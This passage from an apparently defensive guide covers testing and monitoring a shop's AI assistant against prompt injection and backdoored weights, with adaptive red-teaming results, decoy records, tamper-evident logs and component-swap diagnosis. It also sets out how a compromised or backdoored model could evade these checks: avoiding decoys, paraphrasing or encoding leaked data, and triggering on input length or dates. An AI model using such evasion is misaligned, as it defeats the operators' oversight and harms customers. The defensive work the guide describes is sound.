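Even a correct bound can give false reassurance about a backdoor, because an attacker who knows of one case that gets through can train the model to use it every time. For a fixed rule with a limited range of inputs, testing the whole range is better. The shop can try every amount from one penny to £50, which is only 5,000 cases, and then the amounts just above the limit.

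### How tests mislead

A fixed set of attacks soon becomes a poor test, because developers correct the weaknesses it exposes. In CAISI's experiments on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing prompt injection succeeded 11% of the time. The team then developed new attacks against that model, and the best succeeded 81% of the time on held-out tasks. The model is now old, so the gap between the two figures matters more than either one. *Adaptive Attacks Expose Superficial Defenses and User-Underspecification Limits in LLM Agents* likewise found that attacks optimised against a particular defence did far better than fixed ones.

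These experiments tested how well models and their defences resist malicious text. Persuasion can't change a rule that limits refunds, but the rule may still have a flaw that only a persistent attacker finds. *guardscope* counts only one published adaptive test of a monitor that enforces fixed policies. The monitor, Progent, withstood the attack, but the test used a single attack template.

The shop should therefore have people attack the current version of its controls and add every successful attack to its permanent test set. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that, across more than 250,000 attempts on 13 models, attacks that beat the more robust models were especially likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. An attack that gets past the shop's strictest configuration may similarly be the most useful one to try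 on its other assistants.

Testers who know the trigger can also fool themselves. They may filter for that phrase, or watch the logs when they use it, and conclude that their controls would detect a backdoor. The team that plants the marker should keep the trigger secret from the people who run the controls and vary it between tests, using a date in one and an ordinary phrase in another.

Testing the controls one at a time can hide failures they share. For example, if a human reviewer tends to trust the guard model's verdict, the two together may miss far more bad e-mails than their separate results suggest. The operator should test the complete system, then switch off each control in turn to see whether the others still contain the harm.

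Finally, a test may count a permitted refund as a success even when the wrong person gets it. Suppose Ann and Ben each have a £40 order. Ann's parcel arrived and Ben's was lost, but both say theirs is missing. The compromised assistant refunds Ann and refuses Ben. The amount is below the limit, the order is genuine, and the day's total is what the shop expected to pay. A test that checks only those facts passes, even though the refund was owed to Ben. The test also has to check the recipient against the delivery record.

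### Detecting a compromise after launch

A decoy secret is false information that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. The shop can add an invented customer to its order database, with an e-mail address that only the security team monitors. The order tool should never return this record, so if the address receives an e-mail or the record appears in a conversation, that is strong evidence of a leak. Putting a different decoy in each database can show where the data came from. The decoys should look like ordinary records, since a compromised model could learn to avoid a customer called "Test".

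Alpay and Alpay planted similar strings in their tests. They point out that such a string proves a leak if it appears, but its absence doesn't rule one out. A model could paraphrase or encode the information, or leak only real records.

The shop also needs a log that the model can't alter. It should record each proposed call, the monitor's decision and the effect, along with the exact text that entered the model. In Fokou's system, the agent can't read, change or delete the log, and each entry depends on the previous one. If eᵢ is entry i and H is a cryptographic hash function, the digest stored with that entry is

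dᵢ = H(dᵢ₋₁, eᵢ).

Changing an old entry changes its digest and every later one. An intruder with full control of the log could recalculate them all, so the operator should regularly copy the latest digest to a separate system. Checking the log against that copy will then reveal the change.

The operator should set up automatic alerts for unapproved prompt changes, since xAI's users noticed Grok's strange replies before the company said anything. A program outside the application can check every minute that the digest of the prompt in use matches that of the approved prompt. The alerts should go to somebody who can't edit prompts, because otherwise the only warning might go to the person who made the change. The operator can test whether anybody responds by occasionally making an unannounced change.

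### Finding the faulty component

Restoring the approved system prompt is often the quickest response to an incident, but it fixes the problem only if the prompt was at fault. Backdoored weights will still produce the payload the next time their trigger appears. If the altered prompt happened to contain the trigger, restoring the approved one may hide the problem for a while.

To find the fault, the operator replays the suspicious request in an isolated copy and replaces one component at a time with a trusted version. The chat template needs its own test because the GGUF files that Fogel and colleagues studied contain both the template and the weights, so replacing the whole file would change both at once.

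| Component replaced | If the prompt is poisoned | If the template is poisoned | If the weights are backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Payload appears | Payload appears | Payload appears |
| System prompt | Payload stops | Payload appears | Payload appears |
| Chat template | Payload appears | Payload stops | Payload appears |
| Weights | Payload appears | Payload appears | Payload stops |

When the operator replays a request with the approved prompt restored, everything else must stay the same, including the date, the order records and the sampling settings. Some backdoors activate when the input reaches a certain length. If the approved prompt is shorter than the altered one, restoring it could keep such a backdoor from activating, and the operator could wrongly blame the altered prompt. The operator can check for this by replaying the request with enough harmless text added to make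 up the difference.

One clean run proves little if the payload appears only some of the time. If it appears in 40% of replays, five replays would all be clean about 8% of the time, and ten would all be clean about 0.6% of the time, so ten replays per row are a reasonable minimum.

If replacing either the prompt or the weights stops the payload, the attack may need both, for example because the altered prompt contains the trigger for a backdoor in the weights. If no replacement stops it, more than one component may be able to produce the payload, or the fault may be in another part of the application, such as the script that processes the model's output. The "trusted" weights may also have the same backdoor, so the operator should try a model from a different source.

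### Returning to a known-good version

The shop should start limiting the damage before it has a diagnosis. It first disables refunds and outgoing e-mail, while customers use an ordinary web form or talk to staff. It then saves the suspect weights, template, prompt and logs, because overwriting them would destroy the evidence needed for the replays. It should also replace any passwords or keys that the assistant could have exposed.

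The operator then restores the model, template, prompt and configuration as a set that has already passed the tests, because mixing versions could create an untested combination. The saved copies must be somewhere the application can't write to. Before reconnecting the tools, the operator repeats the scripted attacks and the request that exposed the problem.

If the weights are backdoored, last month's "known-good" model may contain the same backdoor, especially if it came from the same developer. Passing a scanner doesn't rule that out. The shop should therefore keep a tested replacement from another source or be ready to run without a model.

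Restoring the software doesn't reverse what the assistant has already done. Fokou's system saves a copy of each file before the agent changes or deletes it, and by default keeps up to 100 copies for up to 30 days. If a backdoor altered records unnoticed for two months, the copies from the first month would be gone. Restoring files also can't recall an e-mail or undo a call to another company's service.

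A rehearsal shows how much harm the assistant could do before the operator regains control. If the assistant sends 200 e-mails an hour and staff take three hours to disable it, up to 600 customers could receive a false message. If practice cuts the response time to 15 minutes, the maximum falls to 50.
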